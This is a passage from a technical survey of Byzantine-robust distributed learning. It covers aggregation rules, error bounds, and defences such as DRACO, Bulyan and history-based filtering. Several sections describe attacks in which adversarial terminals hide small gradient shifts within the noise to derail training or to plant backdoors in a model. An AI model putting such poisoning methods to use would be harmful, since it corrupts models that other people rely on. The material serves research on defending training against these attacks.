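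## 2018 to mid-2019: measuring how far the result is from the best model

In 2018 Yin and colleagues proved a lower limit on the error that any algorithm can achieve, which was needed to determine whether the factor √f in the bound of Chen and colleagues was necessary. They also showed that two simple aggregation rules come close to this limit when the model has few parameters.

### The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean

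Both rules treat the d coordinates of the uploads separately. For each coordinate k, the server takes the k-th number from each of the n uploads and reduces these n numbers to one.

- The coordinate-wise median is the ordinary median of the list.
- The coordinate-wise trimmed mean discards the largest βn and the smallest βn numbers and averages the rest. The server chooses the share β, which must be below one half.

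In symbols, if U_k is the set of numbers left after trimming, the trimmed mean has the k-th coordinate

$$A_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)n}\sum_{x \in U_k} x$$

The seven uploads used earlier, 0.7, 0.95, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 10 and 10, have a median of 1.1. With β = 2/7, the trimmed mean drops the two lowest and two highest uploads and averages the other three to get 1.13. The mean of the five reliable uploads is 1.01. If the two adversaries copy the lowest reliable upload instead, the median becomes 0.95 and the trimmed mean becomes 0.88. The same attack moved Krum's choice to 0.7.

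Trimming works if β is at least δ, the share of adversaries. The server then removes at least as many numbers from each end as there are adversaries, so any adversary's number that remains lies between the smallest and the largest reliable number. In the example, an upload of 10 does no more harm than an upload of 1.3 would.

### An error that no server can avoid

Yin and colleagues proved that, for strongly convex losses in general, no algorithm can guarantee an error below a constant times

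$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

where the error is the distance between the trained model and the one that minimises the expected loss. (This form leaves out the number of parameters, d.) The term 1/√(nm) is the ordinary sampling error with nm samples in total. It would remain if every terminal were reliable.

The term δ/√m is a bias that the adversaries cause. Each reliable terminal has only m samples, so its upload differs from the true value by about 1/√m, and adversaries can hide errors of a similar size among these honest errors. Since adversaries make up a fraction δ of the terminals, they can shift the result by about δ/√m.

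The proof uses the simplest learning problem, estimating the mean of a normal distribution, and makes each terminal an adversary with probability δ. It extends the symmetry argument for the limit of n/2. For example, suppose δ = 0.1, each terminal has m = 10,000 samples with a standard deviation of 1, and the true mean is either 0 or 0.0028. The average of a reliable terminal's samples then has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the bell curves of these averages in the two cases overlap except for about 11 per cent of their area. There is one adversary for every nine reliable terminals, which is also about 11 per cent. In each case the adversaries can therefore supply the missing part of the other curve, so that the server receives the same mixture in both. Any estimate it makes is off by at least 0.0014 in one of the two cases.

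The number of terminals does not appear in this argument, so recruiting more of them does not help if the share of adversaries stays the same. The table gives the two terms for δ = 0.1, ignoring constants.

| Terminals n | Samples per terminal m | Samples in total | Bias δ/√m | Sampling error 1/√(nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 million | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
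| 100 | 1 million | 100 million | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 million | 0.01 | 0.001 |

With 100 terminals and 10,000 samples on each, the bias and the sampling error are both 0.001. Using 100 times as many terminals reduces only the sampling error, while keeping the original 100 terminals and giving each 100 times as many samples reduces both. The last row is closest to a network of phones, each with little data, and its bias is ten times the sampling error.

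The lower limit also bears on the question that Chen and colleagues left open. Their bound is √f times the error without adversaries, 1/√(nm), whereas the limit is 1 + f/√n times that error. With 10,000 terminals and 100 adversaries, the factors are 10 and 2. An algorithm that reached the limit would therefore lose little accuracy if there were far fewer than √n adversaries.

### Which rule reaches the limit

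The trimmed mean does, apart from logarithmic factors and the dependence on d. Yin and colleagues prove this for smooth, strongly convex expected losses when all terminals draw their data from one distribution. They also require every coordinate of the gradient to be sub-exponential, which means roughly that extreme values are at least as rare as under an exponential distribution. This keeps the reliable terminals' numbers in a narrow range, which limits the effect of any adversary's number that survives the trimming.

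The server must choose β in advance, and β appears in the error bound where δ appears in the lower limit. If the server trims 20 per cent from each end when only 2 per cent of the terminals are adversaries, the bias term is ten times larger than necessary.

The median requires no estimate of δ and a milder assumption, that the gradients have bounded variance and bounded skewness (lopsidedness). Its error, however, is of order

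$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}} + \frac{1}{m}$$

The extra 1/m comes from skewness. In a skewed distribution, the median differs from the mean, which is what the server is meant to estimate. Averaging m samples on each terminal makes the distribution of uploads closer to normal, and therefore more symmetric, but some skewness remains. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the median of a single sample is 0.69. The median of an average of ten samples is 0.967, and the median of an average of m samples is about 1/(3m) below the mean.

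Adding terminals does not remove this shortfall either, because it only helps the server locate the wrong centre more precisely. The median therefore matches the lower limit if each terminal has at least about as many samples as there are terminals. With 10,000 terminals, 100 samples on each and no adversaries, 1/m is 0.01, while the sampling error is only 0.001. The trimmed mean avoids the problem because it removes only a share β at each end, which causes a shift proportional to β.

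The theorem on the median has another condition that excludes most models of practical interest. It requires

$$\delta + \sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(1+nm\hat L D)}{n(1-\delta)}} + 0.4748\,\frac{S}{\sqrt m} < \frac12$$

where S bounds the skewness, D is the diameter of the allowed set of models and L̂ measures how quickly the gradients can change. The square root has to stay below one half, so there must be more than four times as many terminals as parameters, even if the logarithm is as small as 1. A network with a million parameters would need over four million terminals.

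The number of rounds the theorems require depends on the shape of the loss. If the total gradient error is Δ, this number is proportional to log(1/Δ) for a strongly convex loss, 1/Δ for a merely convex one, and 1/Δ² for a non-convex one. With Δ = 0.002, a starting distance of 1, an initial excess loss of ½ and a smoothness constant of 1, the merely convex case requires 500 rounds and the non-convex case 250,000.

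Yin and colleagues also analyse a method that needs only one round. Each terminal trains a model fully on its own data and uploads it, and the server takes the coordinate-wise median of the models. For strongly convex quadratic losses, this has the same error rate as the repeated median. For other losses, they report only experiments.

### Experiments with swapped labels

Yin and colleagues tested the rules on the handwritten digits of MNIST, which they divided at random among the terminals. In the multi-round tests, the adversaries replaced every label y with 9 − y, so a 0 became a 9, and then computed gradients correctly from the false data. In the one-round test, the adversaries used random labels. The table shows the percentage of test images that the trained models classified correctly.

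| Model and method | Adversaries | Average, no adversaries | Average | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, many rounds | 2 of 40 | 88.0 | 76.8 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Convolutional network, many rounds | 1 of 10 | 94.3 | 77.3 | 87.4 | 90.7 |
| Logistic regression, one round | 1 of 10 | 91.8 | 83.7 | 89.0 | not tested |

The robust rules recover most of the accuracy that averaging loses. The remaining gap is about one percentage point for logistic regression. For the convolutional network, a neural network designed for images, the gap is 3.6 points with the trimmed mean and 6.9 with the median, although only one terminal in ten was an adversary.

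The swapped labels produce uploads of moderate size, which are harder to spot than huge ones, but this attack is far from the worst case. The adversaries did not look at the other uploads or coordinate their own, so the results are encouraging for crude attacks but provide little evidence about more sophisticated ones. The server also had an advantage, since it set β to exactly the true share of adversaries. The theorem on the median does not cover these runs, because logistic regression on images of 784 pixels with ten possible digits has about 7,840 parameters, and the theorem's condition would then require more than 31,000 terminals instead of the 40 used.

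### The cost of many parameters

The comparison of rates so far has ignored d. When Yin and colleagues include it, the lower limit becomes

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{m}} + \sqrt{\frac{d}{nm}}$$

so a larger model necessarily has a larger sampling error, but not necessarily a larger bias. They acknowledge that their rules may not have the best possible dependence on d. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, show where the loss is hidden. The bound for the median contains a factor for the total noise in a gradient, summed over all its coordinates. If each coordinate has noise of standard deviation 1, that factor is √d, and the bound is of order

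$$\delta\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + \sqrt{\frac{d^2}{nm}}$$

Both terms are √d times larger than in the lower limit. For a million parameters that is a factor of 1,000.

The error grows with the number of parameters, d, because small shifts in each coordinate add up. With δ = 0.1 and m = 10,000, adversaries can shift each coordinate of the median by about 0.001. If they do this in every coordinate of a model with a million parameters, the result moves by a distance of about 1, although no single coordinate looks suspicious. A better proof would not remove this growth, because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, earlier work had shown that the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median all have an error that grows with √d in the worst case.

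Iterative filtering, a remedy from high-dimensional statistics, examines all coordinates of the uploads together. The server finds the direction in which the uploads vary most. If they vary more than noise among honest uploads would explain, it removes or down-weights those far out in that direction and repeats the check. Shifts in a million coordinates, each too small to detect alone, can add up to a clear deviation along one direction.

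*Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared the three rules under assumptions suited to each. Filtering has a gradient error of order √(δ/m) + √(d/(nm)). Its bias does not grow with d, but it grows with √δ instead of δ, which is a disadvantage in small models. If a tenth of the terminals are adversaries and the constants are equal, filtering has less bias than the median when the model has more than ten parameters.

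Filtering requires much more computation from the server than taking the median. Zhu and colleagues estimate about nd operations for the median and about δn²d³ for their basic filter. With 100 terminals, ten adversaries and only 1,000 parameters, the median takes about 10⁵ operations and the filter about 10¹². They add that faster algorithms from the statistical literature could reduce the filter's operations to about nd without worsening the error rate.

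### Held at a saddle point

For neural networks, the guarantees of 2017 and 2018 ensured only a small gradient, which can also occur near a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, as at the middle of a mountain pass. Ordinary gradient descent almost always moves away from a saddle point eventually, because any small displacement in a direction where the loss falls grows from round to round. The 2019 paper by Yin and colleagues shows that adversaries can prevent this escape even when the server uses a robust rule.

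The adversaries can stop the model with only the small error that a robust rule allows. Suppose the server's global gradient is always within a distance Δ of the true gradient, and the adversaries can choose the error within that limit. Wherever the true gradient is shorter than Δ, they can cancel it completely, and the model stops changing.

This does little harm in a convex problem. For the loss (w−1)² and Δ = 0.1, the gradient 2(w−1) is shorter than 0.1 only within 0.05 of the minimum, where the excess loss is at most 0.0025. The non-convex loss ¼(w²−1)² has minima at −1 and 1 and a local maximum at 0, so its gradient, w³ − w, is also small around 0. If training starts at w = 0.05, the true gradient is about −0.05. The adversaries turn it into zero, and the model stays at 0.05 with a loss of about 0.249. The excess loss is about a hundred times greater than in the convex example, even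 though the adversaries' interference is no larger.

A two-parameter example shows why a random nudge may not be enough. Near the origin, let the loss be ½w₁² − (λ/2)w₂², which has a saddle point at zero. The server moves the model to a random point within a distance r of the origin. With exact gradients, each round multiplies w₂ by 1 + γλ, where γ is the step size, and the model leaves with probability one. Adversaries who can cause an error of Δ can cancel the push along w₂ whenever |w₂| ≤ Δ/λ. They hold the model for ever with probability

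$$\frac{2}{\pi}\left(\arcsin q + q\sqrt{1-q^2}\right), \qquad q=\frac{\Delta}{\lambda r}$$

if q is below 1, and with certainty otherwise. At q = 0.5 the probability is 61 per cent, and at q = 0.1 it is 13 per cent. A larger nudge thus helps, as do repeated attempts. Yin and colleagues built an algorithm, ByzantinePGD, on these two observations.

1. The server runs gradient descent with a robust rule until the global gradient is no longer than 3Δ.
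2. It moves the model to a random point in a ball around the current one, whose radius is proportional to Δ^{3/5} and therefore much larger than Δ when Δ is small.
3. It runs a limited number of further rounds. If the model travels beyond a set distance, the server concludes that it has escaped from a saddle point and returns to step 1.
4. Otherwise it goes back and tries another random point. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it accepts the original point as an approximate local minimum.

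The server measures the distance travelled because checking for a drop in loss would require loss values from the terminals, which adversaries could falsify too. The method also assumes that adversaries cannot predict the server's random numbers, so its guarantee does not cover Chen and colleagues' stronger adversaries, who know those numbers.

With high probability, the gradient at the final point has norm at most 4Δ, and the curvature in every direction is above a bound of order −Δ^{2/5}, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on d. Yin and colleagues prove that no algorithm using such inexact gradients can guarantee a gradient norm below Δ/2 or a curvature bound better than −½√Δ.

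The curvature guarantee is weaker in practice than its form suggests. The full bound has a constant of 1,900, which Yin and colleagues did not try to reduce. If the constants that describe the smoothness of the loss are 1, the curvature already cannot be below −1, and the theorem improves on that limit only when Δ is below about 10⁻¹³. The paper more firmly establishes its attack, which shows that a robust gradient and a small final gradient do not together ensure that the model is anywhere near a minimum. Even the local minimum that ByzantinePGD seeks may have a higher loss than the best one.

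### DRACO: several terminals compute the same gradient

All the methods so far accept some error because the server cannot check uploads. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018) object that median-based rules can be very slow in large systems and that their guarantees often require strong assumptions. Their method, *DRACO*, lets the server check uploads by using coding theory, the mathematics of sending extra information so that a receiver can correct errors.

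DRACO uses an allocation table to assign the same data samples to several terminals, which compute the same gradients. Each terminal combines its gradients into a single upload using a prescribed formula, and the server decodes the uploads to obtain the exact sum of the true gradients.

The simplest such code is repetition. Suppose there are nine terminals, one of them an adversary. The server divides them into three groups of three and gives every member of a group the same data. At least two members of each group upload the same correct vector, so the server takes the majority vector from each group and adds the three together. The adversary has no effect, whatever it uploads. The honest vectors within a group must match exactly, so the group's honest members must all use the same samples in each round.

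In the worst case all f adversaries are in one group, so each gradient needs 2f + 1 copies. There cannot be more copies than terminals, so 2f + 1 ≤ n, and the adversaries must be a minority of the terminals. Dong and colleagues also say that the adversaries must number less than half the copies of each sample's gradient, but they conclude that DRACO has no limit on the fraction of adversaries.

Because the server recovers the exact gradient, training converges whenever it would without adversaries, and to the same model. Even the loss summed over all terminals, including the adversaries, is a meaningful target, because reliable terminals hold copies of the adversaries' data. The result has neither the bias δ/√m nor the extra error in d.

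The drawback is that terminals repeat each other's work. With 100 terminals and ten adversaries, 21 terminals must compute each gradient, so the whole network processes about as many different samples per round as five terminals would without replication. In *DETOX* (2019), Rajput, Wang and colleagues proposed combining redundancy with robust aggregation to reduce the burden on each. Comparing a few copies of each gradient removes most of the false results, and a robust rule then deals with the groups in which adversaries had the majority.

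A company can use DRACO in its own data centre, where it may copy the data to any machine. Federated learning needs terminals because people do not want to share the samples on their phones. For other phones to replicate a gradient computed from one person's messages, that person's phone would have to send them the messages. With ten adversaries, it would have to send them to 20 other phones, some of which might themselves be adversaries. DRACO achieves both convergence and optimality, but only if the terminals share their data.

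### The field in mid-2019

The survey by Dong and colleagues sorted the existing methods into four classes. Aggregation-rule methods replace the average. Preprocessing methods process the uploads, or arrange for redundant ones, before the server combines them. Model-based methods change the loss that the terminals minimise. Detection methods try to identify and exclude the adversaries. The survey compared eight methods, including Bulyan, Byzantine SGD and RSA. Bulyan filters the uploads with Krum before combining them, Byzantine SGD tracks each terminal's past uploads, and RSA adds a penalty to the loss. In the table, "server work" is the survey's rating of the computation needed to obtain the global gradient.

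| Class | Method | Losses covered | Share of adversaries | Server work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation rule | Krum | convex, non-convex | below 50% | medium |
| Aggregation rule | Geometric median | convex | below 50% | high |
| Aggregation rule | Coordinate-wise median | convex, non-convex | below 50% | low to medium |
| Aggregation rule | Trimmed mean | convex, non-convex | below 50% | low to medium |
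| Preprocessing | Bulyan | convex, non-convex | below 25% | medium to high |
| Preprocessing | DRACO | convex, non-convex | no limit given | low |
| Model | RSA | convex | no limit given | low |
| Detection | Byzantine SGD | convex | below 50% | low |

The table omits the distance from the best model, although the survey names optimality as one of the two goals of secure learning. It therefore doesn't show that the trimmed mean has a smaller error than the median when terminals hold few samples. DRACO's low rating for server work is also misleading by itself, because replication moves the work to the terminals.

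Dong and colleagues wrongly state in their survey that the time needed to compute the geometric median grows exponentially with the model's dimension d because the server has to solve a convex optimisation problem. Convex problems of this kind do not require exponential time. In the analysis by Chen and colleagues, which the survey cites, the server's work per round is O(nd + fd log³N), which is linear in d.

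The rating "high" can still be fair in a small network. If the constants are 1, the formula gives roughly 26,000d operations for the geometric median with 100 terminals, ten adversaries and a million samples, while Krum needs 10,000d. With 10,000 terminals, 1,000 adversaries and 100 million samples, the geometric median needs about 6 million d and Krum 100 million d.

Dong and colleagues also compared the four aggregation rules on MNIST, using softmax regression, a form of logistic regression for several classes. Two of the ten terminals were adversaries. Training lasted 5,000 rounds, and each terminal used 40 samples per round. The step size in round t was 0.1/√t. In one attack the adversaries uploaded their gradients multiplied by −100, and in the other they uploaded Gaussian noise with mean zero.

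Under reversed gradients, Krum, the geometric median and the trimmed mean performed about equally well. Under Gaussian noise, the geometric median came close to training without adversaries and did better than the other three rules, probably in part because it uses all eight reliable uploads, while Krum uses only one. Each distant upload also has the same limited pull on the geometric median, and random pulls tend to cancel over many rounds, while reversed gradients keep pulling in the same direction.

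Both attacks use uploads that are usually far from the reliable ones, which is the easiest case for any of these rules. An adversary who had read the analyses of 2017 and 2018 would have kept its uploads within the noise of the reliable ones. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault had already described such an attack in the 2018 paper that introduced Bulyan.

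## 2018 to 2022: attacks hidden in gradient noise, and defences that keep a history

Early tests of robust rules used adversaries whose uploads did not resemble gradients. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018), for example, replaced six of 20 uploads with random vectors whose entries had a standard deviation of 200. With the geometric median, the MNIST model trained as well as if all 20 terminals had been reliable. From 2018, however, researchers designed uploads that resembled those from reliable terminals, and these defeated the best-known rules of the previous two years.

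### A large error in one coordinate

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, found a weakness in rules that compare uploads by distance. Suppose a model has a million parameters and the noise in each coordinate of a reliable upload has a standard deviation of 1. The squared errors add up over the coordinates, so a reliable upload is about 1,000 from the true gradient, and two reliable uploads are about 1,414 apart.

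An adversary now uploads the true gradient with one coordinate changed by 1,000. Its squared distance from a reliable upload is about a million from the noise plus a million from the change, so the distance is again about 1,414. Krum cannot distinguish this vector from a reliable one, although one coordinate is wrong by 1,000 standard deviations. The largest error that can be hidden this way grows with √d.

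If the server uses the vector, one parameter moves very far and the others barely change. With a non-convex loss, the model can then settle in a region where every nearby minimum is poor. El Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that "convergence is not enough", because the gradient can vanish as guaranteed and training can still produce a useless model.

The altered number would have little effect on the coordinate-wise median, because the reliable numbers in that coordinate lie close together. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore propose Bulyan, which adds a coordinate-wise step to Krum.

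1. The server runs Krum, moves the chosen upload into a selection set, and repeats this with the remaining uploads until the set has n − 2f members.
2. For each coordinate, it finds the median of the n − 2f selected numbers and averages the n − 4f numbers closest to that median.

The second step keeps an adversary's number only if it is at least as close to the median as some reliable terminal's number. This reduces the possible error in one coordinate from the length of the whole noise vector to about that length divided by √d, or from 1,000 to about 1 in the example.

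Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so it tolerates 24 adversaries among 100 terminals, where Krum tolerates 48. The server discards up to 2f uploads in the first step and 2f numbers per coordinate in the second, and between the steps most of the remaining uploads must come from reliable terminals. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives slightly smaller counts, with n − 2f − 2 selected uploads and n − 4f − 2 averaged numbers. If the server picks uploads one at a time, these counts leave 2f + 3 candidates for the last run of Krum, which is the minimum Krum requires. Picking n − 2f uploads would leave only 2f + 1.

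The same paper gives Bulyan the same noise requirement as Krum. Bulyan prevents large errors in single coordinates, but because of this requirement it does not help late in training, when the gradient is small and the noise is still large.

Xie and colleagues studied another way of spreading damage over coordinates, in which the attacker alters numbers on their way to the server. The false numbers therefore need not all come from the same terminals. With five uploads of five coordinates each, for example, the attacker could change the first number of the first upload, the second number of the second, and so on. Each coordinate would still have four correct numbers out of five, but no upload would be intact. Xie and colleagues prove that any rule that returns one of its inputs, as Krum does, fails under such corruption.

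The coordinate-wise median withstands it as long as fewer than half the numbers in each coordinate are false. The median also tolerates more noise than Krum, since it needs the gradient to be only √(n − f) times as long as the noise. For 100 terminals with 20 adversaries, that is about 9 times, compared with 36 times for Krum. Digital signatures would expose tampering in transit, so this result matters most for systems without them and for hardware that corrupts data before the terminal signs it.

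### A shift of one standard deviation

Bulyan limits the error in each coordinate to roughly the noise in that coordinate. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that an adversary can do serious damage within this limit by changing every coordinate slightly.

The median shows why. Suppose the reliable numbers in a coordinate follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a share δ of the terminals all upload a larger number. Half of all numbers lie below the median, and these are all reliable, so the median moves up to the point with a share 1/(2(1 − δ)) of the reliable numbers below it. The table gives this shift for a large network.

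| Share of adversaries | Largest shift of the median |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14σ |
| 20% | 0.32σ |
| 30% | 0.57σ |
| 40% | 0.97σ |
| 48% | 1.77σ |

Uploading ten million would move the median just as far, but a number near μ + σ also gets past the other rules, so the attacker does not need to know which rule the server uses.

Krum also selects uploads by distance. If an adversary uploads the mean with every coordinate shifted by zσ, the squared distance between this false vector and a reliable upload is about (1 + z²)dσ², compared with about 2dσ² between two reliable uploads. For z below 1, the false vector is therefore closer to the reliable uploads than they are to each other. Adversaries who all send the same vector can use a larger z, because their copies count as neighbours at distance zero. With 25 terminals and five adversaries, Krum picks the false vector for any z up to about 1.25.

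Bulyan fails for both reasons. Its stricter limit on f does not help much, because if all f adversaries enter the selection set, they can make up nearly half of it.

Baruch and colleagues calculate how far the adversaries can shift their false value and still control the median, which requires enough reliable terminals to lie beyond that value. In their example, 24 of 50 terminals are adversaries, so the adversaries need two reliable terminals for a majority of 26, and the formula gives a maximum shift of 1.75σ. The preprint says that enough reliable values will lie beyond this point with high probability, but if the 26 reliable values are normally distributed, two or more exceed 1.75σ in only 28 per cent of cases. At 1σ the figure is 93 per cent. When too few reliable values lie beyond the false one, the attack still moves the median far from the mean, because the median then falls among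 the highest reliable values.

These shifts are harmful because they point in the same direction in every round. Over 100 rounds, independent noise with standard deviation σ adds up to about 10σ, while a constant shift of σ adds up to 100σ.

According to Baruch and colleagues, corrupting 20 per cent of the workers was enough to reduce a model's accuracy by 50 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attacker did not have to see the reliable terminals' uploads, because when all terminals draw data from one distribution, the adversaries can estimate μ and σ from honest computations on their own data.

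Baruch and colleagues also used the permitted range to plant backdoors, which make the model give an answer the attacker chose for particular inputs, such as images with a certain pattern in one corner. They consider this the more interesting aim, because a server that detects failed training will take action. A backdoored model can pass both tests of secure learning. Training converges, and the reliable loss is nearly as low as it should be, because the reliable terminals' data hardly ever contains the pattern.

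### Close to the gradient, but pointing the wrong way

A month later, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) explained the same weakness geometrically in *Fall of Empires*. Many guarantees limit the distance between the server's aggregate and the true gradient, but the loss falls only if the angle between the two is less than 90°. If the permitted error is 0.2 and the gradient has length 10, the aggregate must point in nearly the same direction as the gradient. Once the gradient has shrunk to 0.1, an aggregate within the permitted error can point the opposite way.

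In their toy example, three reliable terminals upload gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which have a mean of 0.1. Two adversaries upload −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which has the opposite sign to the reliable mean, so the server takes a step uphill.

Xie and colleagues prove that this can happen to the median when adversaries fall just short of a majority and every coordinate of the gradient is smaller than σ/√(n − f − 1). With 25 terminals and 12 adversaries, the threshold is 0.29σ. This threshold holds for any noise distribution, but with normal noise the median can fail at larger gradients too. If all 12 adversaries send very low numbers, the median is the lowest of the 13 reliable numbers, which is on average 1.67σ below the mean. Every successful training run eventually reaches gradients this small, because the gradient goes to zero and the noise remains.

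To attack Krum, the adversaries all upload −εḡ, the reliable mean reversed and scaled down by a small ε. Each false vector has many copies at distance zero, while a reliable upload has none, so when n − 2f = 3, only two reliable uploads contribute to a false vector's score. With ε = 0.5, the theorem requires more than 52 reliable terminals, so the smallest case has 103 terminals, 50 of them adversaries. It also requires the reliable uploads to be at least half a gradient length apart and no more than one gradient length from their mean.

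Xie and colleagues' attack is consistent with the theorem of Blanchard and colleagues, whose definition of resilience already includes a condition on direction. The theorem applies only where the gradient is at least η times as long as the noise, and η is about 515 for 103 terminals with 50 adversaries. The attack works where the noise is comparable in size to the gradient.

They tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 25 terminals and started it after 100 epochs, or passes through the data. Twelve adversaries broke the median by sending large reversed gradients, and 11 broke Krum by sending small ones. Both numbers are at or near the most that each rule can tolerate, so the experiment demonstrates a flaw in the guarantees but gives little evidence about networks with a few per cent of adversaries.

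### Why one round is not enough

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proved that improving the aggregation rule alone cannot solve this problem. The theorem covers every memoryless method, which uses only the current round's uploads, and more generally every method whose result does not depend on the order of the uploads within each round. It therefore applies to Krum, Bulyan, the medians and the trimmed mean.

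In a small example, 100 terminals train a model with one parameter, w. In case A, all terminals are reliable, and a random sample gives the gradient w nine times out of ten and w − 10 otherwise. The average gradient is w − 1, so the best model is w = 1. In case B, 80 terminals are reliable and 20 are adversaries. The reliable terminals always upload w, so the best model is w = 0. In each round, a random number of adversaries, ten on average, upload w − 10, and the other adversaries upload w.

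In both cases the server receives about 90 copies of w and ten of w − 10. If it uses only the uploaded values, it learns nothing new from further rounds, and any model it chooses is off by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases. It can soon distinguish the cases if it also records which terminal sent each value, because in case A every terminal occasionally uploads w − 10, while in case B all of these uploads come from the same 20 terminals.

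The theorem shows that for any memoryless method, there is a problem with a strongly convex loss of minimum curvature μ, gradient noise of variance σ², and the same data distribution on every terminal. On this problem, the method's excess loss stays at or above the order of δσ²/μ, however long it trains. As μ approaches zero, the error grows without limit.

In 2018, Yin and colleagues proved a lower bound of δ/√m on the bias when each terminal has m samples. A terminal that draws a fresh sample in each round has used T samples after T rounds, so a server that keeps a complete record could reduce the bias to about δ/√T. A memoryless server treats each round's mini-batch as all the data the terminal has, so its bias does not fall as training continues.

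History helps only if the same terminals are adversaries throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if different terminals can be adversaries in each round, the lower limit applies to all methods. They therefore assume a fixed set of adversaries and suggest that participants register in advance, so that an attacker cannot return under a new name. Their adversary is weaker than the one in Chen and colleagues' 2017 model, which may control different terminals in each round.

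Karimireddy and colleagues also found that the older rules can fail even without adversaries. They made a version of MNIST in which each digit class was half as common as the one before, and divided it at random among 16 terminals, each using one sample per round. Krum, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median all reached only 75 per cent accuracy. The two most common classes made up 75 per cent of the data, and the rules had discarded the gradients of the other eight as outliers. The trimmed mean did not have this problem. Larger mini-batches would reduce the problem for the other rules, because each upload would then mix several classes.

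### The server keeps a record of each terminal

*Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018) introduced ByzantineSGD, a method in which the server accumulates evidence against each terminal over successive rounds and excludes those that fail a test. Baruch and colleagues incorrectly wrote in 2019 that all existing defences treated each round separately.

Let g_{i,s} be the upload of terminal i in round s. The server keeps two running totals for each terminal:

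$$B_i = \sum_{s=1}^{t} g_{i,s}, \qquad A_i = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \langle g_{i,s},\, w_s - w_1\rangle$$

B_i is the sum of the terminal's uploads. A_i weights each upload by how far and in which direction the model had moved from its starting point w_1.

These two totals are enough because of how a false upload does harm. For a convex loss, the excess loss in round s is at most ⟨∇L(w_s), w_s − w*⟩, where w* is the best model. If terminal i uploads the true gradient plus an error e_{i,s}, the damage in that round is governed by ⟨e_{i,s}, w_s − w*⟩. The server does not know w*, but the total can be split:

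$$\sum_s \langle e_{i,s}, w_s - w^*\rangle = \sum_s \langle e_{i,s}, w_s - w_1\rangle + \Big\langle \sum_s e_{i,s},\; w_1 - w^*\Big\rangle$$

The first part is the error in A_i. The second depends on the error in B_i and on the distance between the starting point and w*. An adversary could keep B_i accurate by making errors in one direction when that does harm and in the opposite direction when it does not, but this would show up as an error in A_i. If the totals A_i and B_i both stay close to their true values, the adversary has done little damage.

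The server does not know the true totals either, but it can use medians because most terminals are reliable. It permanently excludes a terminal if A_i or B_i is too far from the median, or if its latest upload differs from a median of that round's uploads by more than 4V, where V is the greatest possible length of the noise in an honest gradient. The last check stops an adversary from sending one enormous vector. The server then adds up the remaining terminals' uploads, divides by n, and takes a step.

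The tests work because random errors partly cancel. Over T rounds, a reliable terminal's noise adds up to about V√T, while a constant bias b adds up to bT. But the thresholds have to be high to keep the server from excluding reliable terminals by accident. With 100 terminals, 10,000 rounds and an allowed failure probability of 1 per cent, the threshold for B_i is about 1,840V. A bias of 0.1V adds up to only 1,000V, so the server would not detect it. In a run of a million rounds, the threshold is about 20,300V, and the same bias would cross it after about 203,000 rounds.

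Alistarh and colleagues prove that, for a smooth convex loss and any share of adversaries below one half, the excess loss of the averaged model after T rounds is of order

$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}} + \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{T}}$$

if one leaves out logarithms and the constants for smoothness, noise and distance. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid the last two terms. The first two would remain without adversaries. To reach an excess loss of 0.01 with 100 terminals and δ = 0.1, each of the three terms requires about 100 rounds. With 10,000 terminals, the middle term requires only one round, but the other two still require 100 each. Once n exceeds 1/δ², further terminals hardly speed up training.

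This result meets both goals of secure learning without copying data between terminals, since the excess loss itself tends to zero. The number of parameters does not appear in it as a separate factor, although V, the length of the whole noise vector, usually grows with the model. The main restriction is convexity. The proof also needs a bound on the noise in every honest gradient, which normally distributed noise does not have, and the server must know that bound to set its thresholds.

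Allen-Zhu, Ebrahimian and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the approach to non-convex losses. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, they prove convergence to a local minimum, a stronger result than reaching a point with a small gradient, but they still assume bounded noise. Their server either excludes suspects permanently or clears its list of suspects at regular intervals. Karimireddy and colleagues consider permanent exclusion high-risk, and they expect the version that clears the list to depend heavily on the interval.

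### Terminals send momentum, and the server clips

Karimireddy and colleagues moved the record-keeping to the terminals. A reliable terminal uploads its momentum, a running average of its gradients, instead of its latest gradient:

$$m_{i,t} = (1-\beta)\,g_{i,t} + \beta\, m_{i,t-1}$$

With β = 0.9, the newest gradient has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, and so on. If the noise is independent from round to round, its variance in the running average is the sum of the squared weights times σ²:

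$$\frac{(1-\beta)^2}{1-\beta^2}\,\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\,\sigma^2 = \frac{0.1}{1.9}\,\sigma^2 \approx 0.053\,\sigma^2$$

The standard deviation falls to 23 per cent of its former value, but a constant shift does not shrink, because the weights add up to one. An adversary that hid at a distance of σ from the mean is now 4.4 standard deviations away, and must reduce its shift to 0.23σ to hide as well as before. With β = 0.99, it must reduce the shift to 0.07σ.

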